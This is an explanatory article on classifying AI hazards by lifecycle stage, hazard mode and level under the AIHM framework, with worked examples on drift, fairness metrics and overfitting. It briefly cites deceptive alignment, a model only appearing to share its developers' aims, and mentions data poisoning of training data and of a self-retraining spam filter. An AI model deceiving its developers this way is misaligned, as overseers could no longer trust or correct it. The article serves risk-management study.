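# Classifying AI hazards by lifecycle stage, hazard mode and hazard level

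## What an AI hazard is and why hazards are classified

An AI hazard is something about an artificial intelligence system that can lead to harm. Engineers took the word from fields such as machine safety, where people have listed and ranked hazards for decades. AI hazards are varied. For example, wrong labels in a set of training images can cause an accident, and so can an operator who trusts a screen too much. A data scientist can correct the labels months before release, but the operator's misplaced trust may not show until the system is running, and dealing with it takes people who know the control room. Risk managers classify hazards so that someone who can fix each hazard looks for it at the right time, using a method that can find it.

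One scheme for classifying hazards is the AI Hazard Management (AIHM) framework. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), four researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, list 24 hazards and classify each by lifecycle stage, hazard mode and hazard level. They found the existing international guidance on AI risk too abstract to put into practice, and the European Commission had just proposed an AI Act that would require a risk management process for high-risk systems. Most of their terms predate modern AI, and they use one of them in an unusual way.

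### From hazard to harm

The usual starting point is *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm.

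The IEC gives "drowning hazard" as an example of naming a hazard after the harm people expect from it. A garden pond is a hazard even when the gate is locked and no child is nearby. A hazardous situation arises when a toddler is alone on the lawn. Falling into the pond is the hazardous event, and drowning is the harm.

Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the pond, these are how often small children are in the garden, how easily they slip, and whether an adult is close enough to pull them out. A fence lowers the exposure but does not change the severity. Filling in the pond removes the hazard, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reminds developers of advanced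 AI that safety engineers try to remove hazards first.

"Combination" doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Many assessors multiply them, but this stops being useful at the extremes. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending civilisation, the severity looks infinite. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring risk to be reduced until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

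Most AI systems produce information, which adds a link to the chain from hazard to harm because somebody has to act on the information. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* explains to medical device manufacturers that wrong information on a display injures nobody directly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a language model, a system that generates text, whose output carries biases that harm some groups and favour others. Suppose an employer uses this model to summarise job applications. The biased output is the hazard, the applicants are in a hazardous situation, a skewed summary is the hazardous event, and the harm is that the employer turns away a qualified person. Khlaaf rates the severity of biased output as "critical", a class that includes consequential errors affecting many individuals,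 and its likelihood as "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. These ratings only illustrate the method, and Khlaaf regards working out real failure probabilities for AI systems as an open problem.

The machinery standard ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, according to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), so a lost job offer would not count. Guide 51's wider definition would not obviously cover it either. Definitions written for AI often add violations of fundamental rights.

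Definitions of "risk" vary too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Guide 51 with ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so risk can include opportunities. The related term "risk source" means any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A hazard can be a risk source, according to a note in the offshore-oil standard ISO 17776 (reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Hazard*), but so can something that threatens only a company's profits. Schnitzer and colleagues take their process from ISO 31000 and their definitions of risk and hazard from Guide 51. They also want to cover legal, economic and reputational risks, and they switch between "risk source", "root cause" and "hazard" with little explanation.

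### Four meanings of "AI hazard"

Khlaaf complains that the AI literature often treats "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as interchangeable. Even authors who define their terms carefully disagree about what an AI hazard is. European standards bodies have drafted their own definitions for use with the AI Act.

Some researchers keep Guide 51's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. Feakins and colleagues apply the guide's vocabulary unchanged to the most capable general-purpose models. Their two examples of hazardous events are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

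System safety engineers treat hazards as conditions. Khlaaf defines them as conditions that can result in a system producing harm or other undesirable effects. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in NDIA slides, describes a hazard as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. This approach focuses first on the state of the whole system and then on what caused it.

AIHM's definition of a hazard developed from car safety standards. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, ties a hazard to a malfunctioning part. That works for brakes, but a neural network can fail to detect a cyclist even when no part has malfunctioned. A later standard, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), starts from the behaviour the designers want. Its users try to reduce the set of driving scenarios in which they cannot assure that behaviour. Schnitzer and colleagues extend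 this idea to AI in general and define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to uphold its intended functionality. The intended functionality depends on the application. A classifier should classify correctly, and a tool that screens CVs should also treat men and women alike.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) needed terms for reporting AI incidents and hazards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that led to harm, and an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses therefore count as hazards, and harm includes human rights violations and disruption of critical infrastructure. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) and the OECD's *Overview and methodology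 of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeat this wording. The latter also describes how language models sort news reports into incidents and hazards. The monitor counts only hazards that reach the news, which seems slightly inconsistent with Perset and Aranda's note that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context.

Applied to the employer's language model, the four definitions pick out different things:

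| Meaning of "hazard" | Who uses it | The hazard in the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|
| Potential source of harm | ISO/IEC | The model's biased summaries |
| Condition that can result in harm | Khlaaf | An employer relying on a model that writes biased summaries |
| Underlying cause of lost intended functionality | Schnitzer and colleagues | Training data that misrepresent a group of applicants |
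| Event that could plausibly lead to an incident | Perset and Aranda | A skewed shortlist that a recruiter catches before any rejection goes out |

### Calling a cause a hazard

Schnitzer and colleagues apply the word "hazard" to earlier causes for a practical reason. An AI system learns its behaviour from large amounts of data, which makes it hard to evaluate directly in operation, but the problems that degrade it are systematic and arise throughout its lifecycle. A team can, for example, check its data labels before it has a model to test. The same causes also recur across projects, which makes a general list of AI hazards possible. Overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it handles new ones badly, can lead to a wrong credit score in one project and a misread X-ray in another, and the resulting harms have little in common.

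The drawback is that the risk arithmetic no longer applies directly. For example, AIHM's list includes insufficient documentation of the development work. The severity of this hazard is hard to rate because a missing document harms nobody directly, and the harm it contributes to may lie several steps away. AIHM's users therefore judge the impact of a hazard against an acceptance criterion, a threshold or condition that they fix in advance. They take severity into account when they choose the threshold. Schnitzer and colleagues note that a missed positive case could do more damage in a medical system than in one that ranks job applicants, so the medical team should set a stricter threshold.

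Removing an AI hazard also achieves less than removing a physical one. Filling in a pond prevents anyone from drowning in it, but an AI system may still fail for some other reason after its data labels are corrected. A team could bring every hazard on its list below its threshold and still not know how likely the system is to hurt someone.

A deeper problem is that AIHM's definition excludes harm from systems that work exactly as planned. Khlaaf insists that safety engineers must look for harm that arises from a system's intent as well as from failures to meet it. If a government builds a face-recognition system to track dissidents and it recognises them without error, the system has lost none of its intended functionality, so by AIHM's definition it has no hazard. Schnitzer and colleagues partly address this by writing fairness and similar demands into the intended functionality. For example,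 "harming users' data privacy", one of the 24 hazards, fits the definition only if protecting privacy is part of what the system is for. But this approach covers only the harms that the specification's writers thought of and cared about.

Defining a hazard by its cause avoids having to decide how much damage a flaw must do before it counts. One example is goal misspecification, where developers train a system towards a goal that differs from what they want. Some work on AI safety considers only catastrophic outcomes, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether the flaw then becomes a hazardous event only once it does billions of dollars of damage. In AIHM it would count from the start, provided it stops the system from doing what it is for.

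### Hazard lists and failure analysis

Schnitzer and colleagues name two older tools as precedents. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the parts of a system. An engineer lists the ways each component can fail, traces how each failure affects the rest of the system, and ranks the failures to decide which need a remedy. For example, a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, each with its own consequences.

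Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits hardware, where engineers have measured how often parts break, but Khlaaf argues that it suits AI badly. Software fails because of design flaws rather than wear, and only a change to the design or its documentation removes them. FMEA suits machine learning even less, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer who analyzes each part separately will also miss failures that emerge only when the parts work together. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for component defects, as part of a wider analysis of the whole system.

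A preliminary hazard list records the hazards a team can foresee early in a project, when there is little design to analyze. The team draws partly on the history of similar systems to write the list, then works through it in a preliminary hazard analysis. The analysis appears in the US military standard *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), and the later *MIL-STD-882C* separates the list (Task 201) from the analysis (Task 202).

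Some hazard lists cover a whole sector. Annex I of the EU's 2006 machinery directive covers hazards of machinery in general, so the maker of a new press has a starting point. Schnitzer and colleagues set out to give AI developers the same kind of help, and drew their entries from literature on safety, ethics and security across several industries. Unlike moving blades and hot surfaces, which injure people directly, entries such as overfitting and an untrustworthy data source are problems that arise while people build a system, and someone still has to work out what injury might follow.

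A list's usefulness also depends on its coverage. Schnitzer and colleagues describe their list as an initial one. They assembled it around a single industrial case, and it deals mainly with deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI. Khlaaf also objects that catalogues of AI harms do not show how a harm applies to a particular system or how probable it is. AIHM addresses the first objection by having domain experts and data scientists strike out the hazards that do not apply to their case and record why, but this step does not estimate how probable the remaining harms are.

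### One risk, several causes

Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car to show why causes need classifying. They cite Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, which found that standard detection models were significantly better at spotting light-skinned pedestrians than dark-skinned ones. The risk is clear, because the car is more likely to overlook, and so to hit, a person with darker skin, but the cause is harder to identify.

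A pedestrian detector may miss dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people because of its data. If the training images contain few dark-skinned pedestrians, the model has little to learn from. This shortage can arise when a team collects the images or later, when it prepares them. The cause may also be the model's design. Developers train a model to reduce a loss function, a formula that scores its errors. If the formula counts every missed pedestrian equally, getting better at detecting a small group reduces the loss only slightly. Or the team may have chosen a poor performance metric. Suppose a test set has 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned pedestrians, and the detector finds 95% of the first group and 80% of the second. The overall score of 93.5% looks respectable, but it doesn't show that the detector misses dark-skinned pedestrians at four times the rate of light-skinned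 ones.

These causes can occur together, and fixing one may leave the others in place. New photographs will help where data is scarce, but a team that reports only the overall score will not learn whether the photographs closed the gap.

Schnitzer and colleagues classify each hazard on the list by when, how and where to address it. "When" is the stage of the system's lifecycle, from scoping to monitoring and maintenance, and the earlier a team can act the better. "How" is the hazard's mode. Technical hazards have metrics and fixes that can run automatically. Socio-technical hazards need human judgement about social values. Procedural hazards arise from the way people work, and call for documented reasons and a second reader. "Where" is the hazard's level, which is either the AI system (the software) or the AI application (the software together with its hardware and surroundings). Level does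 not measure severity. For the pedestrian detector, discriminatory bias in the training data belongs to the data collection and preparation stage, is socio-technical, and is at the AI system level, so the developer is mainly responsible for dealing with it.

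## Lifecycle stage: when a hazard arises and when to treat it

For AIHM's first axis, time, Schnitzer and colleagues divide an AI system's life into five stages and give each of their 24 hazards one or more stage numbers. At each stage, the team using AIHM assesses the relevant hazards with that stage's number. If a hazard has an unsuitable number, the team will therefore assess it at the wrong time.

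### The five stages

In the first stage, scoping, the team decides what the system is for, where it will work, how well it must perform and how much it will do without human help. A typical hazard here is an inadequate description of the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work. If the designers of a delivery robot don't specify whether it has to drive in snow, their colleagues won't know whether to collect pictures of snow or test the robot in it. The team may also choose the wrong degree of automation, or overlook how much computing power the system needs.

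In the second stage, data collection and preparation, the team obtains examples, cleans and labels them, and splits them into sets for training, validation and testing. More hazards start here than at any other stage. An attacker may slip malicious examples into the data (data poisoning), and simulated examples may differ from real ones in ways that affect the model. The team may also misuse the split. If it trains the model on the test set, it can no longer tell how the model will handle new cases.

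In the next stage, modelling, the developers choose a type of model and train it. Hazards that arise at this stage include overfitting and a lack of robustness, where a slight change in the input greatly changes the output. The model may also fail on rare or ambiguous inputs, or give no reliable indication of its confidence.

In the fourth stage, evaluation and deployment, the team runs its final tests and puts the system into use. The only new hazard is that data from real operation may differ from the test set, but the team also revisits several hazards from the scoping stage. For example, the degree of automation is listed under stages 1, 4 and 5, so the team reconsiders it once they can see the system in use.

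In the last stage, monitoring and maintenance, staff watch the running system and repair or retrain it. They look for data drift, where the inputs come to differ from the training data, and concept drift, where the relationship between the inputs and the correct output changes.

Schnitzer and colleagues found that published lifecycle models describe the same process and differ mainly in how finely they divide it. They split development into a data stage and a modelling stage because data are important in machine learning and many hazards arise from them. They merged evaluation with deployment because developers evaluate a system throughout development, and the remaining hazards tend to emerge in the final evaluation before release.

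### Other ways to divide the lifecycle

One of the models they consulted is CRISP-ML(Q), a process for industrial machine-learning projects. In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) adapted it from an older process for data mining, the search for patterns in data. They added a phase for monitoring and maintenance because a deployed model has to keep making decisions for years. They also added quality checks to every phase, though they warn that safety-critical systems might need more.

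The international standard *Information technology* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 22989, lists eight lifecycle stages, from inception to retirement. A second standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), or ISO/IEC 5338, builds on that list but prescribes no particular lifecycle. Its stages show how activities depend on each other, and a team may repeat stages, run them in parallel or return to earlier ones.

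Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow the lifecycle for a different purpose, to explain how machine learning harms particular groups of people. They name seven sources of harm, which they call biases. Their first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, had six, and they added learning bias in 2021.

The table lines these models up with AIHM's stages. The match is approximate.

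| AIHM | CRISP-ML(Q) | ISO/IEC 22989 | Sources of harm in Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Business and data understanding | Inception | None |
| Data collection and preparation | Business and data understanding; data preparation | Design and development | Historical, representation and measurement bias |
| Modelling | Modelling | Design and development | Aggregation and learning bias |
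| Evaluation and deployment | Evaluation; deployment | Verification and validation; deployment | Evaluation and deployment bias |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Monitoring and maintenance | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation | Deployment bias, if misuse starts later |
| None | None | Retirement | None |

Some hazards fall at different stages in different lifecycle models. In CRISP-ML(Q), the team collects data and checks their quality in the first phase, because the available data often change which business goals are realistic. Suppose a bank wants to detect fraud in a country it has just entered and has only forty known cases. Studer and colleagues would have the bank discover this while deciding whether to go ahead, and stop or pause the project if it can't get enough data. AIHM places insufficient data representation in stage 2, after the bank has settled the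 scope.

By contrast, developers using AIHM deal with robustness and explainability during modelling, while they can still change the model easily. Users of CRISP-ML(Q) choose their measures for both during modelling but examine the results in the evaluation phase. After a poor result, they may return to modelling or end the project.

Keeping evaluation separate also creates a clear decision point. In CRISP-ML(Q), domain experts and machine-learning experts compare the results with the success criteria from the first phase and decide whether to deploy. AIHM's teams set acceptance criteria too, but a combined stage doesn't show which of them must be met before anyone outside the company relies on the system. However, Studer and colleagues want teams to repeat the evaluation during deployment, under conditions increasingly close to real use. This supports Schnitzer and colleagues' view that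 evaluation and deployment are hard to separate.

The ISO/IEC list has no separate stage for data. If AIHM had used it, 14 of the 24 hazards would first have appeared under "design and development", and a team would have learned little from the stage number about when to look for them.

### Matching the fix to the source

Suresh and Guttag show why it matters to find the stage where a hazard arises. In one of their examples, a medical researcher finds that her model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague is building a model to predict which job applicants will make suitable lab technicians, and it rates women lower than men. He also adds more women to his data, but this doesn't help, because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the new ratings are as biased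 against women as the old ones.

They explain the difference by describing machine learning as a chain of functions. Let *X* be what the developers want to know about each person and *Y* what they want to predict. In the hiring case, these might be a candidate's experience and real ability. A sampling function *s* determines which people are in the data. A function *r* turns experience into something measurable, such as a list of past jobs, and a function *t* turns ability into a label, such as a manager's rating. The model learns a function *f* from the measured inputs to the labels. A function *k* scores the model, and a function *h* covers whatever happens between the model's output and the final decision.

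Collecting more data changes *s*, which helped the heart-attack model because it had seen too few women. It wouldn't help in the hiring case, where the fault is in *t*, because every new record passes through the same *t*. According to the first version of the paper, if a measurement is only noisy, a model with enough data will still learn roughly the right relationship. Errors that differ between groups are more serious, because more data won't average them out.

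Both faults belong to AIHM's second stage, so the colleague couldn't have worked out what to do from the stage number alone. He would have needed the individual entries, which separate insufficient data representation from incorrect labels and discriminatory bias.

Two of Suresh and Guttag's sources, historical bias and deployment bias, fit AIHM's stages badly. Historical bias exists before anyone collects data. A model can learn harmful stereotypes from a perfect sample of accurate records because the world they describe is unfair. AIHM's entry on discriminatory data bias describes shortcomings in the data, which accurate records don't obviously have. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a tool that predicts reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. AIHM mentions misuse only as a result of telling users too little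 about the system.

### What a retirement stage would add

The lifecycle in AIHM ends with monitoring and maintenance. Schnitzer and colleagues write that this matches the models they consulted, but they cite a draft of ISO/IEC 5338, and the published version continues to retirement. They may have left out retirement because they define an AI hazard as a cause of lost functionality, and a system that has been switched off has no functionality to lose.

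An AI system can still do damage after it is retired. Suppose a hospital replaces a model that reads X-rays and leaves the training images on an old server. AIHM lists harm to data privacy only under data collection and preparation, which the hospital finished years ago, so someone using AIHM would not be prompted to look for the images at any later stage. ISO/IEC 5338 extends the ordinary disposal process for software to data. It covers the security and privacy risks of leftover data and any rules that require an organisation to keep some of it. India adopted the standard word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024).

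Other lifecycles have a separate stage for decommissioning. The standard ISO/IEC 8183 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out ten stages for data, and the last two are data decommissioning and system decommissioning. It is sensible to separate these because a company may delete old data while the model is still running, or keep records after shutting it down. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* has only three main phases, and one of them is "retire".

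A retirement stage would also require someone to decide when to stop using the system. AIHM lets a team retrain a model that is getting worse or add safeguards, but it has no stage for planning a safe shutdown. People may depend on the system by the time it is shut down, and they will need another way to do the work.

### Four senses of "when"

"When" can refer to four different times in the life of a hazard. The hazard originates when someone makes a mistake or leaves something out, and it becomes visible when someone could notice it with the checks in use. The other two are the time when it is easiest to treat and the time when it causes harm. These times can be far apart, as with wrong data labels.

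Studer and colleagues give the example of a factory that wants to automate a quality check. The manual check fails 3% of the time, so the new system has to be more than 97% accurate. Suppose the factory makes brake discs and pays a contractor to label photographs of them. The instructions mention cracks but don't specify whether hairline cracks count as defects, and the contractor's staff label discs with hairline cracks as sound.

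The wrong labels arise in AIHM's second stage. The gap in the instructions may have arisen earlier, if nobody defined a crack during scoping. Suresh and Guttag would call this measurement bias, because the label is a poor proxy for the disc's real condition.

An experienced inspector who checks a sample could find the error the same afternoon. Otherwise it may stay hidden for a long time. Training looks normal, because the model learns to pass discs with hairline cracks, as the labels indicate. The final test may look normal too. Suppose the test set has 1,000 discs, 20 of them with hairline cracks, and the contractor has labelled all 20 as sound. The model passes those 20 and makes mistakes on 20 others. Measured against the labels, it is right on 980 discs, or 98%, and meets the target. It is actually right on only 960, or 96%, which is worse than the manual check it replaces.

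Studer and colleagues recommend that different teams collect the training and test data, using different procedures, so that the two sets don't share faults. ISO/IEC 5338 gives similar advice, using the example of a model that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because all the training pictures of wolves were taken in winter. For the brake discs, someone would have to examine the test discs by a more reliable method, such as microscopy, because new photographs labelled by the same people from the same instructions could have the same faults.

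The hazard is easiest to treat before labelling starts, by adding one sentence to the instructions. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends labellers who know the subject and have trained on the labelling tool, and a review of their work where the risk justifies it. After release, the factory would have to find out which versions of the model were trained on the bad labels, correct the labels, retrain and retest the model, and perhaps recall the discs. A record of data lineage, showing where data came from and what happened to them, lets engineers trace a failure back to a batch of labels and then forward to every product version that used it. This is especially useful when, as here, one company made the error and another discovers it.

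Harm occurs when a disc breaks on the road, possibly years after the contractor finished. Other hazards can cause harm much sooner. If a thief copies patient records while a team is still preparing them for training, the patients lose their privacy before any model exists.

AIHM gives incorrect labels the number 2, which marks both the stage where they arise and the stage where they are easiest to treat. Schnitzer and colleagues present the axis as showing when to address hazards, but they mostly explain it by when hazards emerge. These two stages are often the same, and drift is the main exception.

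### "As early as possible" and drift

The usual argument for AIHM's rule of treating hazards as early as possible is that it costs less. Studer and colleagues expect early quality checks to pay for themselves because errors become more expensive to fix as a project grows more complex. They don't measure this, but the brake disc example suggests why it is plausible.

Drift is harder to treat early because it hasn't happened yet. In data drift, the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, moves away from that of the training data. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, *P(Y|X)*, changes. ISO/IEC 5338 gives the example of predicting the price of land. Data drift occurs if a model that learned from sales of farmland starts to receive city plots. Concept drift occurs if the economy changes and the same plot sells for a different price.

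Studer and colleagues list three causes of such changes. The world may change, quickly for share prices and very slowly for the appearance of elephants. Hardware ages, so sensors become noisier or fail. Somebody may also update a connected system, for instance by changing the units of a signal, without telling the people who run the model. A notification rule agreed before release can prevent this last problem. Sensor ageing is predictable enough to plan for, but a sudden change in the market usually isn't.

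Much of the work on drift therefore belongs to development, even though the drift appears later. Before release, a team can save the statistics of its training data, decide how large a deviation should trigger action, and set aside money for retraining. In their case study of a fault detector for power grids, Schnitzer and colleagues similarly propose retraining the model for a new location in advance and then comparing operational data with the training data at regular intervals.

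Their hazard list doesn't reflect this, because it gives both kinds of drift only the number 5. A team that follows the numbers strictly won't consider drift until the system is running. By then the team may have no training statistics to compare with and no budget for retraining. Adding an earlier number to both entries would fix this without changing the scheme, which already gives several numbers to hazards such as the wrong degree of automation.

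Concept drift can also go undetected after it begins. A team that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand can measure its errors a day later, but a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay a five-year loan may wait years to learn the outcomes. Until then, the bank can only check whether the inputs and predictions look unusual, and they may look normal even as the predictions get worse.

Acting early has its own risks. A threshold for drift that a team sets before release is partly a guess, because nobody has yet seen how much the inputs vary in normal operation. An early fix can also cause a new problem later. Suresh and Guttag describe differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model reveals about the people in its data. It also reduces the influence of groups with few examples, so the model becomes less accurate for them. A team that uses this method has to check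 again for unequal performance, which it can only do once it has a model to test.

### Systems that keep learning

AIHM's stages are easiest to follow when a model stops changing at release, but some models keep changing. ISO/IEC 22989 defines continuous learning as incremental training while the system is in operation. In such a system, data collection, modelling and evaluation continue during the monitoring and maintenance stage, so the hazards of those stages are present then too.

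A spam filter that retrains every night on its users' clicks can receive wrong labels and poisoned data long after release, although AIHM lists both hazards only under stage 2. When a user moves a message out of the spam folder, the software records it as "not spam", so spammers can open accounts and do this with their own messages. The stage numbers still work if the team treats them as names for activities instead of calendar periods, and reviews the data, modelling and evaluation hazards for every update. People can't do this by hand every night, so the developers have to design automatic checks before the filter goes live.

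ISO/IEC 5338 recommends that developers of a system that learns without human involvement include an automatic rollback to an earlier version when the model crosses a set threshold. They can also limit its outputs, or switch to a safer model when something looks wrong. The earlier standard's example lifecycle shows continuous validation, the regular testing of a model in use, only for systems that keep learning. ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to all AI systems, since a model that never changes can still suffer from drift.

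A fixed model can also affect the data used to train its successor. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factories where managers measure quality by counting workers' errors. If managers watch one site more closely, they will record more errors there, and may then watch it even more closely because of the higher count. A model trained on these records could direct still more attention to that site, and the next version would be trained on the resulting records.

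How well a rollback works for the spam filter depends on the test that triggers it. If the operators test each new version on a fixed set of old messages, the set goes out of date, and the software may undo a change that helped the filter adapt to new kinds of spam. If they refresh the set from users' clicks, the spammers' labels get into the test as well. So someone has to keep labelling fresh messages by hand for as long as the filter runs.

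## Hazard mode: which methods detect and treat a hazard

AIHM's second axis, hazard mode, sorts hazards by the methods that can assess and treat them. For example, a data scientist can detect overfitting with a few lines of code, but no standard test shows whether a developer had good reasons for choosing a particular model.

Schnitzer and colleagues class 11 of the 24 hazards as technical, 10 as procedural and 3 as socio-technical. Technical hazards cause technical deficiencies in the system, and software may be able to assess and treat them automatically. Socio-technical hazards can also have metrics, but people have to weigh social values when they choose one. Procedural hazards come from developers' decisions and actions, and are hard to quantify.

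### Overfitting, a technical hazard

To detect overfitting, developers compare a model's performance on its training data with its performance on validation data, which they kept out of training. Suppose a model that reads X-rays classifies 99% of the training images correctly but only 81% of the validation images. The gap of 18 percentage points suggests that the model has learned details of particular training images that don't help it classify new ones.

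A common treatment is regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In one standard version, the developers add a penalty to the loss function:

loss = error on the training data + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The weights are the numbers that change as the model learns. Large weights allow a small difference in the input to change the output a lot, so the penalty limits how closely the model fits individual examples. The developers train the model with several values of λ and keep the one that gives the best validation result. Suppose the model now scores 93% on the training images and 89% on the validation images. Its accuracy has fallen on the training images but risen on new ones, which are the only ones that matter to patients.

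A program can run all of this overnight, but people have to set it up sensibly. If λ is too large, the model underfits and performs badly on both the training and validation sets. AIHM treats overfitting and underfitting as one hazard. A limit on the gap between the training and validation scores would miss underfitting, because the gap is then small, so the team also needs to set a minimum score on the validation images.

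The comparison also depends on how the team divided the data. If X-rays of the same patient are in both sets, the model may do well on the validation images by recognising the patient, which would hide the overfitting. Inappropriate data splitting is a separate hazard on the list, and Schnitzer and colleagues class it as procedural.

### Discriminatory data bias, a socio-technical hazard

Suppose an employer uses a tool to choose which applicants to interview. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in A and 20 in B. The tool selects exactly the 70 qualified applicants.

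Whether the tool is fair depends on the metric. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of qualified applicants that the tool selects, is 100% in both groups, so the tool treats the groups equally by this metric. The selection rate, the share of all applicants that the tool selects, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, so an applicant from group A is two and a half times as likely to get an interview.

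A more accurate tool can't resolve this, since this one is already perfect. The conflict comes from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, and let the false-positive rate (FPR) be the share of unqualified applicants that the tool selects. Then

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their selection rates differ by

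(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (TPR − FPR)

Here the difference in selection rates is 0.3 × (TPR − FPR). It is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means the tool is as likely to select an unqualified applicant as a qualified one. So if the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, any useful tool with equal error rates will select them at different rates.

The employer can still equalise the selection rates by accepting different error rates. The table assumes that the tool always picks qualified people first.

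| Whom the tool selects | Selection rate, A and B | True-positive rate, A and B | Unqualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70 qualified applicants | 50% and 20% | 100% and 100% | 0 |
| 35 people from each group | 35% and 35% | 70% and 100% | 15, all from B |
| 50 people from each group | 50% and 50% | 100% and 100% | 30, all from B |

If the employer selects 35 people from each group, it turns away 15 qualified people from group A. If it selects 50 from each group, it turns away no qualified people but interviews 30 who can't do the job. That may be acceptable for a first interview, but it would not be for a tool that licensed pilots.

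The calculation also assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, the labels were ratings by people who were biased against women. Suppose managers here underrated 20 capable people in group B. Then 40 people in that group could do the job, but the tool selects only half of them, while it selects every capable person in group A. The true-positive rate calculated from the managers' ratings is still 100% for both groups. The gap in selection rates would give the employer a reason to check the ratings, although the gap alone can't show that they are wrong.

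Software can calculate the rates, but people who know the job, the law and the applicants' circumstances have to decide which rate matters and how large a difference to tolerate. The treatment depends on what they think caused the difference. If the ratings are biased, new assessors can rate the earlier candidates again using written criteria. If the data contain too few people from group B, the employer can collect more. If the ratings are right and group B had fewer chances to qualify, better data won't close the gap, and the employer has to decide whether to widen the shortlist or offer training.

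In the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that a system can pass the fairness test of demographic parity, meaning equal selection rates across groups, and still do harm just by existing.

### Poor model design choice, a procedural hazard

Suppose a developer at a hospital wants to predict which patients will have to return within a month. She has the records of 600 patients, and she chooses a neural network with two million weights. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest asking the developer for a written rationale and having a second person check that it is correct and sensible. A useful rationale would list the alternatives she considered and explain why she rejected them. The reviewer might ask why she didn't try logistic regression, a simple statistical method that needs much less data. She can then change the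 design or compare the two methods.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by AIHM's lead author and a mostly different team, turns this review into a requirement that an auditor can check with a yes or no. At least *n* independent experts must have reviewed and approved the rationale, and *n* depends on how critical the application is. The requirement is easy to audit, but the number of approvals doesn't show how carefully the experts read the rationale. Experts who all work with neural networks may also share a preference for using one.

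Schnitzer and colleagues say that no quantitative methods exist for procedural hazards, which seems too strong. The hospital's reviewer could have someone train both models and compare their validation errors, which would test the choice directly. Software can also catch one kind of bad data splitting by searching for images that are in both the training and test sets. A written rationale is still useful for decisions that nobody has thought of a way to test.

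### Disputed placements

Schnitzer and colleagues class lack of explainability as socio-technical, as NIST did in its 2022 draft, while Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues list it as a technical issue. Both placements are reasonable because the name covers two different problems. NIST took explainability to be about how users perceive a model's workings, but AIHM's entry is mainly about developers, who may miss faults in a model or its data if they can't follow how the model works. Developers need an explanation that matches what the model does, and they can test this automatically, for example by removing the inputs that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation he can understand, and the bank can only find out whether he does by asking people like him.

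AIHM has a separate entry for an inappropriate degree of transparency to end users, and classes it as procedural. This classification is harder to defend, because how much users need to know depends on who they are and what they use the system for, and judging that seems to take the kind of human input that defines the socio-technical mode. In their power-grid case study, Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that there is no general way to measure transparency numerically, and they base their judgement on what the users already know. NIST also had trouble placing transparency in its *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), an earlier discussion paper, where it appears both as a matter of how people perceive AI systems and as a guiding principle alongside fairness and accountability.

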